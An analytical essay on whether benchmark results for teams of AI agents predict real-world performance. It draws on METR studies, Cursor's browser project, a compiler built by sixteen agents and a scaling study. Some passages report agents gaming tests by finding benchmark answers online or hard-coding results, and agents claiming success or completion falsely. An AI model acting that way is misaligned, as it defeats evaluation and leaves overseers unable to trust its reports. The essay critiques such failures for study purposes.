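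The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by automatic tests (35 points without the adjustment), and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some changes for style, and others because the code did not solve the problem or broke something else.

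Unlike human programmers, the agents could not respond to the maintainers' comments. Doing so would probably have made some of their rejected work acceptable. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models. METR found some signs that the gap was widening over time, but they disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available when released.

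Tests can also be too lenient. According to OpenAI, some tests in SWE-Bench Pro check so little that incomplete work passes. The best models' scores on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of its tasks are broken, a model must pass at least a third of the broken ones to reach 80%.

On balance, automatic tests seem to make agents look better than they are. It is less clear whether the tests favour teams or single agents, because METR's reviewers judged only work by single agents. Code from several agents might be less consistent in style, which tests would miss. But a team could include an agent that checks documentation and formatting, and the team would get no credit for this on a benchmark that scores only working code. In fields without automatic tests, researchers must decide from the start who or what will judge the work.

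### Shortcuts

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. They used language models to search 1,634 of the logs, from three of the benchmarks, for behaviour that the scores did not reflect.

In one of the three, AssistantBench, agents research questions on the web. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online, for example by looking the benchmark up on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results straight into their code so it would pass the tests. In METR's 2025 study, several agents also found the human programmer's solution on the web, and METR excluded those runs.

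Researchers can also introduce a shortcut by accident. Kapoor and colleagues used a ready-made agent for a customer-service benchmark. After paying for the runs, they discovered that the agent's instructions contained examples from the benchmark, so they discarded the results.

Technical faults lower scores, unlike shortcuts, which inflate them. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Eight answers found online would hardly change an average over hundreds of runs, but shortcuts could still distort comparisons between teams of different sizes, since only one member has to find the answer and share it with the others.

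### Years of history, months of work

Most benchmark tasks are self-contained, while employees rely on what they remember about a project. Kwa and colleagues measured how much this knowledge matters using a handful of problems from METR's own code. Skilled contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

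The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the staff's times would suggest. On one task, writing simple comments in ten files, staff finished in under five minutes, but the agents failed in all 30 attempts. These models are now old and the sample is tiny, but the comparison matters for any benchmark that measures agents against outsiders. METR advises readers of its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who knows the project.

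A project's history could help or hurt a team relative to a single agent. An old project often has conventions that settle questions agents would otherwise have to negotiate, such as what a function should do by default. But every agent on the team has to learn those conventions, so five agents might each read documents that a single agent would read only once.

Long and short tasks also pose different problems for testing. METR considers its own measurements unreliable for tasks that would take a person more than 16 hours. Longer tests may be scarce partly because most tasks of that length are not fully self-contained, as a commenter argues in the online discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*. Short tests don't show how errors build up over a longer job. If an agent gets each stage of a job right 95% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it completes ten stages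 without an error 60% of the time and twenty stages 36% of the time.

But short tasks can also understate the value of teams. Agents have to agree on how to divide a job whether it lasts ten minutes or three months, and this is a smaller share of the work on a long job. A long job may also involve more text than one agent can consider at once, which is one of the main reasons to use a team. A task that fits comfortably within one agent's limits does little to test this advantage.

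### Team members and their goals

A department usually includes people with different training and experience, while many experiments use several copies of one model, which tend to have the same weaknesses. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input, and that agents tend to reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently.

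Whether a team's agents are identical matters most when they review one another's work. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, two reviewers will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they have exactly the same blind spots. Experiments with identical agents may therefore understate how well a mixed team can check its work, though they may be a fair guide for a company that runs all its agents on one model. Mixed teams can also have problems that identical ones don't, such as a fast agent having to wait for a slow one.

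Agents in experiments also usually share one goal, because a single score covers the whole team. Reid and colleagues point out that agents' interests can conflict even when one organisation controls them all. For example, a company might tell its purchasing agent to keep stocks low and its sales agent never to run out. Each could do well by its own measure while the company loses money. An agent might also withhold information that would help a colleague if sharing it would hurt its own results. Experiments with a shared goal leave these problems out, so they probably overstate how well teams would work across several departments.

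### The price of a mistake

When an agent fails a benchmark task, it loses a point, and the researchers start the next run with fresh files. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of their tasks carry a penalty for a single mistake, partly because they also had people attempt the tasks for comparison, and such penalties would have made those attempts more expensive.

Very different failures can also get the same score. Kapoor and colleagues point out that on web-browsing benchmarks, an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details both score zero. In their logs, some agents booked flights with the wrong card.

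A success rate that counts all failures equally can rank the more costly system first. In an invented example, a single agent for a booking service completes 95 of 100 bookings. Four of its failures cost $20 each in staff time, but in the fifth it charges the wrong customer, which costs $5,000. A pair of agents, one of which checks the other's payments, completes 90 bookings and hands the other ten back to staff at $20 each. The single agent has the higher success rate, but its failures cost $5,080 and the pair's cost $200. When errors are expensive, a plain success rate tends to undervalue agents that check others' work.

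### How much do the differences matter together?

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the combined effect by rating tasks for *messiness*. They listed 16 properties that make real work harder than a typical test, such as a changing environment, mistakes that can't be undone, unclear scoring and the need to coordinate with others in real time. A task gets one point for each property it has. Their tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

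For tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by roughly 8%. Messiness explained about a quarter of the differences in success that length did not explain. The researchers chose properties they expected to give agents trouble, so the ratings may exaggerate the effect, especially for later models with other weaknesses. No task scored above 8, so the ratings can't be used to predict how agents would do on the messiest real work.

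Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model scored more than 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been METR's main result. But messier tasks also tended to be longer, so part of the low score reflects their length. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and cleaner halves between January 2023 and May 2025. The score on messy tasks is therefore out of date, but messiness may still make a task harder.

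This evidence doesn't directly measure the effect on teams, because all the agents worked alone and none of the tasks required them to deal with another autonomous agent. Changing requirements and hidden dependencies seem likely to hurt teams more than single agents, since they create more to communicate, but the messiness ratings can't confirm this.

### Why researchers simplify

The usual reply to these objections is that an experiment has to simplify to identify a cause. In a real project, the dependencies, the client, the staff and the deadline all change at once, so nobody can tell which slowed the team down. Mieczkowski and colleagues assigned the work in advance to separate the effect of the task's structure from that of poor coordination.

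The simplification worked for that question. Teams on highly parallel and highly serial jobs received their assignments in the same way, so being given a plan could not by itself explain why the parallel jobs gained more. The result would be misleading only if planning were so much harder for parallel jobs that it cancelled their advantage.

The same simplification worked badly when the researchers compared assigned teams with self-organising ones, because only the assigned teams got the free plan.

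Simplifying a task is safe when the missing feature would affect both sides of a comparison about equally, or not differently enough to change which side wins. Researchers can check this by putting the feature back. Kwa and colleagues did so with their scrambled folder, but they changed the file names and the instructions together, so they had to read the logs to work out why o1 improved. A cleaner test for agent teams would hide the dependencies in half the runs and change nothing else. If teams with assigned work still finished first, listing the dependencies in advance would not have changed which side won.

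## What do agent teams in real use show?

Several companies have published accounts of using agent teams on jobs where nobody had listed the dependencies in advance. Some of these jobs are far larger than any in the experiments. But most of the accounts come from companies that sell agents, and few compare the team with a single agent.

Four accounts are detailed enough to compare. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes a product that answers questions by searching the web. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how agents built a web browser at Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas,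 Pinto and colleagues, 2026) follows an engineer who used four agents to build a digital-signature service at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco.

| Project | Agents | Who divides the work | Time and cost | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | A lead agent and usually 3 to 5 subagents | The lead agent | About 15 times the tokens of a chat | A person asks the question |
| Compiler | 16 | Each agent picks its own tasks | Two weeks, just under $20,000 | A researcher built the tests |
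| Browser | Hundreds at once | Planner agents | About a week, trillions of tokens | Engineers rewrote the instructions between runs |
| Signature service | 4 | The engineer | Nine weeks, about R$66,000 including tools | The engineer directed and checked the work |

### Dividing up a search

In one of Anthropic's examples, agents were asked to name every board member of the technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A lead agent planned the search, started several subagents that looked up different companies at the same time, and combined their findings. A single agent, which had to search one company after another, failed to find the answer.

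On Anthropic's internal test, the team did 90.2% better than a single agent. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40%, the team would have scored about 76%. None of the other three accounts has a comparable figure.

The comparison favours the team, though, because the team used far more computing. Anthropic says a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team uses about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. The company attributes the team's advantage mainly to the extra tokens. A more useful comparison for customers would give a single agent the same budget, which it could use to search for longer or make several attempts. The single agent might still do worse, because it can consider only a limited amount of text at once.

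Anthropic also had to stop the lead agent from using a team unnecessarily. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions.

Searching suits a team because the subagents can't damage one another's work. Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that the subagents work on different parts of the question and change nothing the others use. Most of the multi-agent products it looked at needed little coordination. In some, several copies of a model attempt the same problem separately. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, concludes that it is easier to build teams that mainly read than teams that mainly write.

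### How Cursor arrived at planners

Cursor's engineers tried several ways of organising the browser project before one worked. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the failures in some detail.

He first asked one agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, to plan and build the browser. It lost track of what it was doing and often reported success when far from finished. This attempt is the closest the project has to a single-agent baseline. But Cursor later switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the company found better at long jobs, so some of the later improvement may have come from the change of model.

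Next, agents with equal status shared a file that listed who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got through only as much work as one to three. By Amdahl's law, twenty agents would be twice as fast as one if 47% of the work could not be split up, and three times as fast if 30% could not. The bottleneck was mostly the lock rather than anything specific to browsers.

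Replacing the locks with a looser system reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None of them was responsible for the whole browser.

Cursor then had a planner set out the work in advance and a lead agent carry out the plan. The team had to wait for its slowest worker and could not easily adjust to new problems. So Cursor gave the planning to the lead agent as well. With so many duties, that agent sometimes stopped assigning work, did tasks itself or declared the job finished too early.

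In Cursor's final design, a planner breaks the job into tasks but writes no code. It can hand a large area to another planner. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and reports back to the planner that requested it. Workers don't communicate with one another. Cursor had also used an agent to check and merge the workers' code, but removed it because hundreds of workers were queuing for its approval.

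### Did the browser work?

The team wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week. At its busiest, it saved about 1,000 changes an hour, with about 2,000 agents running at once (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). These numbers measure activity and would be just as high if much of the code were unnecessary or wrong.

Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works". A Cursor engineer told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he would not yet replace Chrome with it. Goldman describes the system as buggy, incomplete and expensive to run. In *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents*, embedding-shape argues that Cursor implied success without enough evidence.

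Nobody intervened once the week-long run had started, but people did substantial work between runs. An early version's design could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original instructions. The agents also used outside software libraries in a browser they were supposed to write from scratch, so the engineers listed the forbidden libraries for a later run. A company that copied Cursor's final agent-team design to build a different product would probably have to make its own corrections between runs.

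In another Cursor experiment, closer to ordinary company work, agents spent three weeks moving the company's own code from one user-interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it "still needs careful review". That review could be a large part of the job, since maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

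### A compiler without a coordinator

Carlini's sixteen agents had no coordinator and could not message one another. An agent claimed a task by creating a file named after it, and if two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes with the other agents' and started afresh on a new task. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

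The result was a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with none. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and judged it a competent textbook implementation.

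For much of the project, the work was easy to divide because the test suites contained hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could pick a different failing test and fix its cause. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively a single large test. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so having sixteen agents didn't help.

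Carlini solved this by changing the test to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to lie in that selection. Since different agents got different selections, they found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

This was a clever way to turn one job into many, but it depended on having a working compiler to compare against. A company building a new product usually has no such reference. Carlini also put most of his own effort into the tests and other feedback the agents relied on, and the $20,000 covers only the use of the model. He compared successive Claude models on this project but didn't compare one agent with sixteen, so the experiment doesn't show how much the team contributed.

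Claiming tasks with locks worked for Carlini's sixteen agents but failed for Cursor's twenty. One likely reason is that Cursor's agents all had to lock the same file, while Carlini's created a separate file for each task and rarely had to wait. The test suites also gave Carlini's agents an obvious next job, whereas Cursor's agents had to decide what a browser needed. The two projects also used different models, and neither company tried the other's design, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

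### Cognition's change of mind

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published an essay in June 2025 called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Its main example, retold in *Cognition / Devin*, is a team of agents building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent draws a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., and another makes a bird that doesn't look like part of a game. The agent in charge then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

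Giving both subagents the original request would not fully solve this, because a team makes many more decisions as it works. Walden Yan of Cognition said in remarks published by jxnl.co (2025) that an agent's actions often reflect decisions it never states. Another agent that can't see those decisions may decide differently. Something similar happened in CooperBench, where agents agreed on which lines to edit but not on what the code should do.

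Ten months later, Cognition announced that a narrower class of teams did work, in which several agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". This means that agents can help with research, planning or review as long as only one writes at a time. For example, ZenML, a software company that summarised the essay, reports that Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and that 58% of those bugs are severe. To judge the reviewer, one would also need to know how many bugs it misses and how many of its warnings are false. ZenML adds that communication between agents remains difficult.

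Cognition's own product, Devin, is less strict than this rule. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduces a coordinator that splits a large job among several copies of Devin, each on a separate virtual machine, and resolves any conflicts between their results. The copies can all write code at the same time. But the suggested jobs, such as replacing a set of icons throughout a product or checking each page of a website, are easy to split into separate parts. Cognition gives no success rates for these jobs.

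### One engineer and four agents

Itaú had planned for four engineers to build the signature service in six three-week sprints, but one engineer with four agents finished it in three sprints. One agent turned the product's goals into requirements, a second wrote detailed specifications, and two others wrote the code. The engineer checked all the agents' work on the core business rules and left routine parts, such as connections between systems, to an agent working alone.

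Vilas Boas and colleagues report that this halved the delivery time compared with the plan. By their figures, the old team usually delivered four or five features in four sprints, so it would have needed four or five sprints for this project's five features. One engineer finished them in three, which is 25% to 40% less time. The saving in labour is larger, because the old team had four engineers.

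Their figures for effort are less reliable. The bank scores the size of each job in complexity points, and the paper reports that the hours needed per point fell by 51%, from 8.93 to 2.2. That would be a 75% fall, and the 2.2 hours can't be right either. At that rate, the project's 890 points would have taken one person 218 hours a week for nine weeks, and a week has only 168 hours. Elsewhere in the paper, 2.2 is the number of points completed per hour, which works out at a plausible 45 hours a week. The comparison with the old team probably confused hours per point with points per hour.

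The quality results look good, with one defect found before release and none afterwards. All 113 integration tests passed, but they had to, because the bank's system blocks any feature that fails one. The engineer accepted 90% of the agents' code without major changes at the first review. But the engineer was also a co-author of the paper and the project's main observer, and nobody outside the bank audited the figures.

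Much of the time saved came from having fewer people to coordinate. Questions that used to wait days for a meeting between specialists now took the engineer minutes to settle with an agent. The engineer decided what each agent would do and checked the specifications that linked their work, so the agents did not have to negotiate with one another. The result is therefore evidence for having a person direct several agents, but provides little evidence about agents that organise themselves.

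It also depended on the engineer, who had eight years of experience, four of them at the bank, and could recognise when the agents had misunderstood an older system. Undocumented rules in those systems were the most common cause of rework. Vilas Boas and colleagues suggest that two engineers with a part-time product specialist would be safer, because a project that depends on one person stops if that person leaves.

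### How much success varies within one company

Agents' success rates can differ widely between kinds of task, even within one company using the same tools. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training and failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

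If a department gave its agents equal numbers of these two kinds of task, they would succeed 52% of the time. If nine in ten tasks were the harder kind, they would succeed about 30% of the time. A department could not have predicted either rate from the average of 46%.

The difference between the two kinds of task is 54 percentage points. In CooperBench, GPT-5 scored 20 points lower when two agents shared the work than when one did it all. These numbers measure different things, but they suggest that a firm should consider which tasks it gives to agents before it considers how to organise them. OpenAI's figures measure how often agents succeed, so they don't show whether a team would have done better than a single agent.

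Some tasks counted as successes also needed human help. In OpenAI's data from September, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power, so the agents' contribution is hard to isolate.

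### What a published success can show

Sixteen agents wrote a compiler that can build Linux, which shows that such a project is possible for an agent team, even without a comparison to other methods. But published successes don't show how often agent teams succeed, because companies choose which projects to write about. If twenty firms tried an agent team on a large project and only the three that succeeded published an account, readers would see only successes, although the success rate was 15%.

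Usage figures have a similar problem. Agents' share of the changes to Cognition's own code rose from 16% to 80%, according to the podcast Latent Space. This shows that the company relies on its own product, which it would want to do anyway, but not how valuable the changes were or whether several agents produced them together.

Admissions of failure are more convincing, because a company that sells agents has good reason to leave them out. Lin's account of the designs that Cursor abandoned is probably the most useful part of these reports for anyone building a team of agents. But Cursor tried the designs one after another while also changing the models and the instructions, so smaller differences between the designs could be accidental, although large failures, such as twenty agents doing the work of two or three, are unlikely to be.

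### Do deployed teams follow the experiments' advice?

Agent teams in real use mostly bear out the simulated results. In Mieczkowski's experiments, teams that divided the work themselves were slower than a single agent, and Cursor gave up on that arrangement for much the same reason. None of the four projects ended up with agents negotiating who does what. In three of them, a lead agent, a planner or a person assigns the work. Cursor's workers don't exchange messages at all, which is consistent with CooperBench's finding that messages made almost no difference to the final result.

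The compiler project fits the same pattern even though it had no coordinator. Its test suites served much of a coordinator's purpose, since each failing test was a small task that an agent could take without asking anyone. Once the tests no longer divided the work, the agents overwrote one another's changes, as agents had in the experiments.

The experiments and real use differ more clearly on planning ahead. Mieczkowski's fastest teams followed a fixed plan, while Cursor found such plans too rigid and let its planners keep adding tasks during the work. This is probably because nobody at Cursor could have listed all the dependencies in a browser before the agents started, as the researchers had done for their small jobs. Fixed plans also made Cursor's team wait for its slowest worker, a delay that Mieczkowski and colleagues had measured on a much smaller scale.

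The effect of team size is harder to compare because the two sources measure different things. In CooperBench, success fell as teams grew from two agents to four. Cursor ran hundreds of agents and reports that token output grew in proportion to team size. Twice as many tokens may not produce twice as many working features, especially if agents use some of them to repair one another's mistakes. Token output could keep rising long after a team has passed the size at which it works fastest.

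The experiments also leave less room to fix mistakes. In CooperBench, nobody gets to repair the combined code, whereas Cursor's agents could leave a fault for another agent to fix later. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, work slowed badly because many agents rushed to fix the same small fault and got in one another's way. Allowing a few errors at a time made the team faster, although Lin expects that a product would need a final clean-up before release. Some of the failures counted in the experiments might therefore be only delays in a long project, provided somebody notices the fault before it does harm. A browser that nobody uses yet can stay broken for an afternoon, but a bank that left a fault in its payment system for that long could charge thousands of customers the wrong amount.

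## Do the findings hold when the kind of task changes?

Most of the agent teams described so far wrote software or searched the web, but a firm may want a team to analyse company accounts or answer customers. Kim, Gu and colleagues made the largest controlled comparison across different kinds of work in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They found that the same team design raised success by 81% on financial questions and halved it in a planning game. They also produced a formula for predicting which design suits a task, but it is much less reliable for new kinds of task than they first reported.

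### Five designs, six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an *independent* team, three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, three agents work under a coordinator for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
- In a *hybrid* team, a coordinator directs the work, but the agents can also exchange a limited number of messages.

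The decentralised agents in Mieczkowski's experiments divided a job into parts, while these agents debated an answer, so a result for one kind of decentralised team may not apply to the other.

The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the most recent from late 2025. They gave every design the same tools and task instructions, and matched the computing budgets at an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

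The designs still used different amounts of computation. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralised team took 27.7. The two succeeded about equally often, but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token, so the team must have used roughly three times as many tokens. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, add that Kim and colleagues describe no token limit on individual attempts.

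The table gives the range across the four kinds of team, averaged over models. The single-agent averages in the last two rows come from adding up the individual models' results.

| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Success of one agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 50 | 35% | +57% to +80.8% |
| WorkBench | Email, calendars and other office jobs | 100 | 63% | −11% to +6% |
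| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 100 | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 100 | 57% | −70% to −39% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 20 | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs typed at a computer's command line | 20 | 34% | −19% to +2% |

These changes are relative. On Finance Agent, centralised teams raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28 percentage points. But averaged over the first four benchmarks, centralised teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and single agents 46.6%. The averages hide how much the choice of design can matter on a single benchmark.

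### Why finance gained and crafting lost

Records of individual runs offer a possible explanation. In one PlanCraft task, the agent has to make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite onto the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to make the wall. But looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can see the materials, so only the third agent did anything useful. The team used much of its budget on messages about a three-step job.

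A single agent answering a financial question about a merger searched the news, skimmed company filings and then read other sources one at a time, covering too few. A centralised team could examine several sources at once. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog, Kim and Liu (2026) give the example of agents that separately analyse a company's revenue, costs and competitors.

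Financial analysis is therefore a more *decomposable task*, one that splits into parts agents can do independently. Amdahl's law describes how decomposability affects a team's speed. Here, decomposability affected success because each agent had only a limited number of steps.

Kim and colleagues measured decomposability only as part of a complexity score. They scored each benchmark from 0 to 1 based on how strictly its steps depend on one another, how much the situation changes during a task, and how badly teams had done on it. Because of that last part, a firm couldn't calculate the score for a new task without first trying teams on it. The score also doesn't fit their own results well. They estimate that teams hurt performance above about 0.40, but Finance Agent scores 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419. All four kinds of team also did worse than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified, which scores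 only 0.255.

Decomposability still seems the best explanation for the contrast between finance and crafting, since in the records agents did useful work in finance and pointless work in crafting. But a single agent also did worse on the finance benchmark, which left teams more room to improve. Mieczkowski and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the dependencies within each job. A similar test in PlanCraft could compare making one object that takes many steps with making several unrelated objects.

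A task's field alone does not show whether agents can divide the work. Anthropic's team of agents did far better than a single agent on the company's own search tasks, while centralised teams gained only 0.2% on BrowseComp-Plus. The models and budgets differed, but the kinds of question may also have affected the results. Agents can easily share the work of listing many companies' board members, but finding one obscure fact may require an agent to follow each clue to the next.

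### Predicting success with a formula

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to help firms choose a design before building one. It predicts the success rate of a *configuration*, meaning one model in one design on one benchmark, from the model's general ability, the number of agents, the number of tools, the success rate of a single agent and several measures of coordination.

They judged the formula by R², which compares its errors with those from simply predicting the average every time:

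R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Suppose three configurations succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. The squared differences from the 50% average add up to 400 + 0 + 400 = 800. If a formula predicts 40%, 50% and 60%, its squared errors add up to 100 + 0 + 100 = 200, so R² is 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. Perfect predictions would give 1, and predicting 50% every time would give 0.

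A formula can fit the results it comes from and still fail on others. Researchers check this with a *held-out test*, in which they hide some results, fit the formula to the rest and predict the hidden ones. Kim and colleagues hid a fifth of the configurations at a time. When the hidden results included GPT-5 in a centralised team on Finance Agent, for example, the formula was usually still fitted to results from GPT-5 mini in the same kind of team on the same questions.

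A firm that wants agents to review contracts has no such neighbouring results. A more relevant test would hold out a whole benchmark and predict its results from the others. The two versions of the study differ sharply on how well this works.

| | December 2025 | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| R² with a fifth of configurations hidden | 0.513 | 0.373 |
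| Result with a whole benchmark hidden | R² of 0.89 | Success rates are hard to predict |
| Benefit of a more capable model | Grows with capability | Stays the same |
| Extra cost of coordination when a task has many tools | Statistically significant | Not statistically significant |

The figure of 0.89 was surprising from the start, because an unfamiliar kind of task should be harder to predict than a new configuration of a familiar one. Yet 0.89 is much higher than 0.513, and higher even than the 0.589 that the formula reached on the results used to fit it. The 0.89 may describe something other than individual success rates, but either way, the revision doesn't support the claim that the formula can predict success in a new field.

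An R² of 0.373 is modest even for familiar benchmarks. It means the formula's typical error is only about a fifth smaller than the error from always predicting the average.

### What the coordination measures add

Most of the formula's predictive power comes from the model's capability, the number of tools in the task and the number of agents. A formula with only these reaches an R² of 0.360. Adding the measures of coordination, the success of a single agent and the interactions between them raises R² to 0.373, but increases the number of fitted values from 4 to 20. Kim and colleagues compared four versions of the formula, and the full one ranked last on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra fitted values.

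The coordination measures add little partly because each design has the same values on every benchmark. For example, in the formula a hybrid team always takes 515% more turns than a single agent, whether the task is crafting a wall or analysing a merger. The measures therefore can't be used to tell which tasks need more coordination.

One of the measures, efficiency, also contains the outcome that the formula is supposed to predict, because it is a design's average success rate divided by its number of turns relative to a single agent. Hybrid teams succeeded 45.2% of the time and took 6.15 times as many turns as a single agent, so their efficiency is 0.452/6.15 = 0.074. Nobody can calculate a new design's efficiency without first measuring how often it succeeds.

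### Choosing a design

A firm choosing a design needs only a correct ranking of the options, not exact success rates. Kim and Liu reported that the formula identifies the best design for 87% of "unseen task configurations". In the revision, Kim and colleagues explain that they ran this test within benchmarks, so the formula had already been fitted to data from other configurations on the same tasks.

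Choosing at random among five designs would be right 20% of the time, and a formula that uses only the model's capability is right 54% of the time. A tougher baseline would be to pick whichever design did best with the other models on the same benchmark, which on PlanCraft would mean always choosing a single agent. This rule might do well without any formula, but it would be no use for a new field.

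The formula gave poor recommendations when the researchers tested it on three newer models, even though the tasks came from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark it already covered. Its recommendation was a hybrid team every time, with a predicted success rate of 56%.

| Model | One agent | Hybrid team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 39% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 40% | 48% |

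With GPT-5.2, following the formula would have given worse results than using no team. The best team in each case was either centralised or decentralised.

In the December version, Kim and colleagues also reported that the ranking of designs was stable across domains, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89. This measure compares two rankings pair by pair, and ranges from −1 if every pair is reversed to 1 if every pair is in the same order.

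Their average results don't look stable between finance and crafting. In finance, the order from best to worst was centralised, decentralised, hybrid, independent and single. In crafting, it was single, hybrid, decentralised, centralised and independent. Of the ten possible pairs, three are in the same order and seven are reversed, so τ is (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4. The only agreement is that independent teams did worse than the other three kinds of team, and that doesn't hold on Terminal-Bench, where independent teams came first, with 63 successes in 180 attempts against 62 for a single agent.

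### Six benchmarks, not 260 independent results

Results from the same benchmark have a lot in common, because every model and design attempts the same tasks with the same tools. Testing another model on Finance Agent gives more information about financial questions but none about contracts or medical records. The study therefore has six cases for comparing kinds of task, rather than 260.

Kim and colleagues concluded in December that the overhead of teamwork does the most harm on tasks with many tools. Of their six benchmarks, WorkBench has 16 tools and the others have between 2 and 7, so almost all the evidence about tasks with many tools comes from WorkBench. But decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on that benchmark.

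The revision includes a statistical correction for grouped results, which raised the p-value for the link between tools and a team's efficiency from 0.002 to 0.205. A p-value of 0.002 means that a pattern this strong would be very unlikely if there were no real link, while 0.205 is weak evidence. Such corrections can be too strict with only six groups, so the link may still be real.

The two coding benchmarks also have few tasks. With 20 tasks per configuration, each task changes the score by five percentage points, and the margin of error is about 20 points in either direction. The 2% loss for hybrid teams on SWE-bench Verified is a difference of 92 successes instead of 94 in 180 attempts. Repeating the runs could easily reverse a difference that small. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), designs built on GPT-5-mini succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks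 they solved at least once.

### Where one agent already does well

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) named the journal version of their study *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The title refers to their best-known rule, that a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time.

The threshold is the single-agent success rate at which adding agents has no net effect in the formula. The effect is +0.040 when single-agent success is average and falls by 0.236 for each standard deviation above that, so it reaches zero at 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, or about 45% success. But the +0.040 estimate is so uncertain that the true value could be zero or negative, so the threshold could be well above or below 45%.

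The evidence for the effect that produces the threshold is also weaker than it first appears, with a p-value of 0.105. Kim and colleagues call the effect their most robust finding and give a p-value of 0.004 after correcting for grouping, but that p-value is for the success of a single agent. It mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

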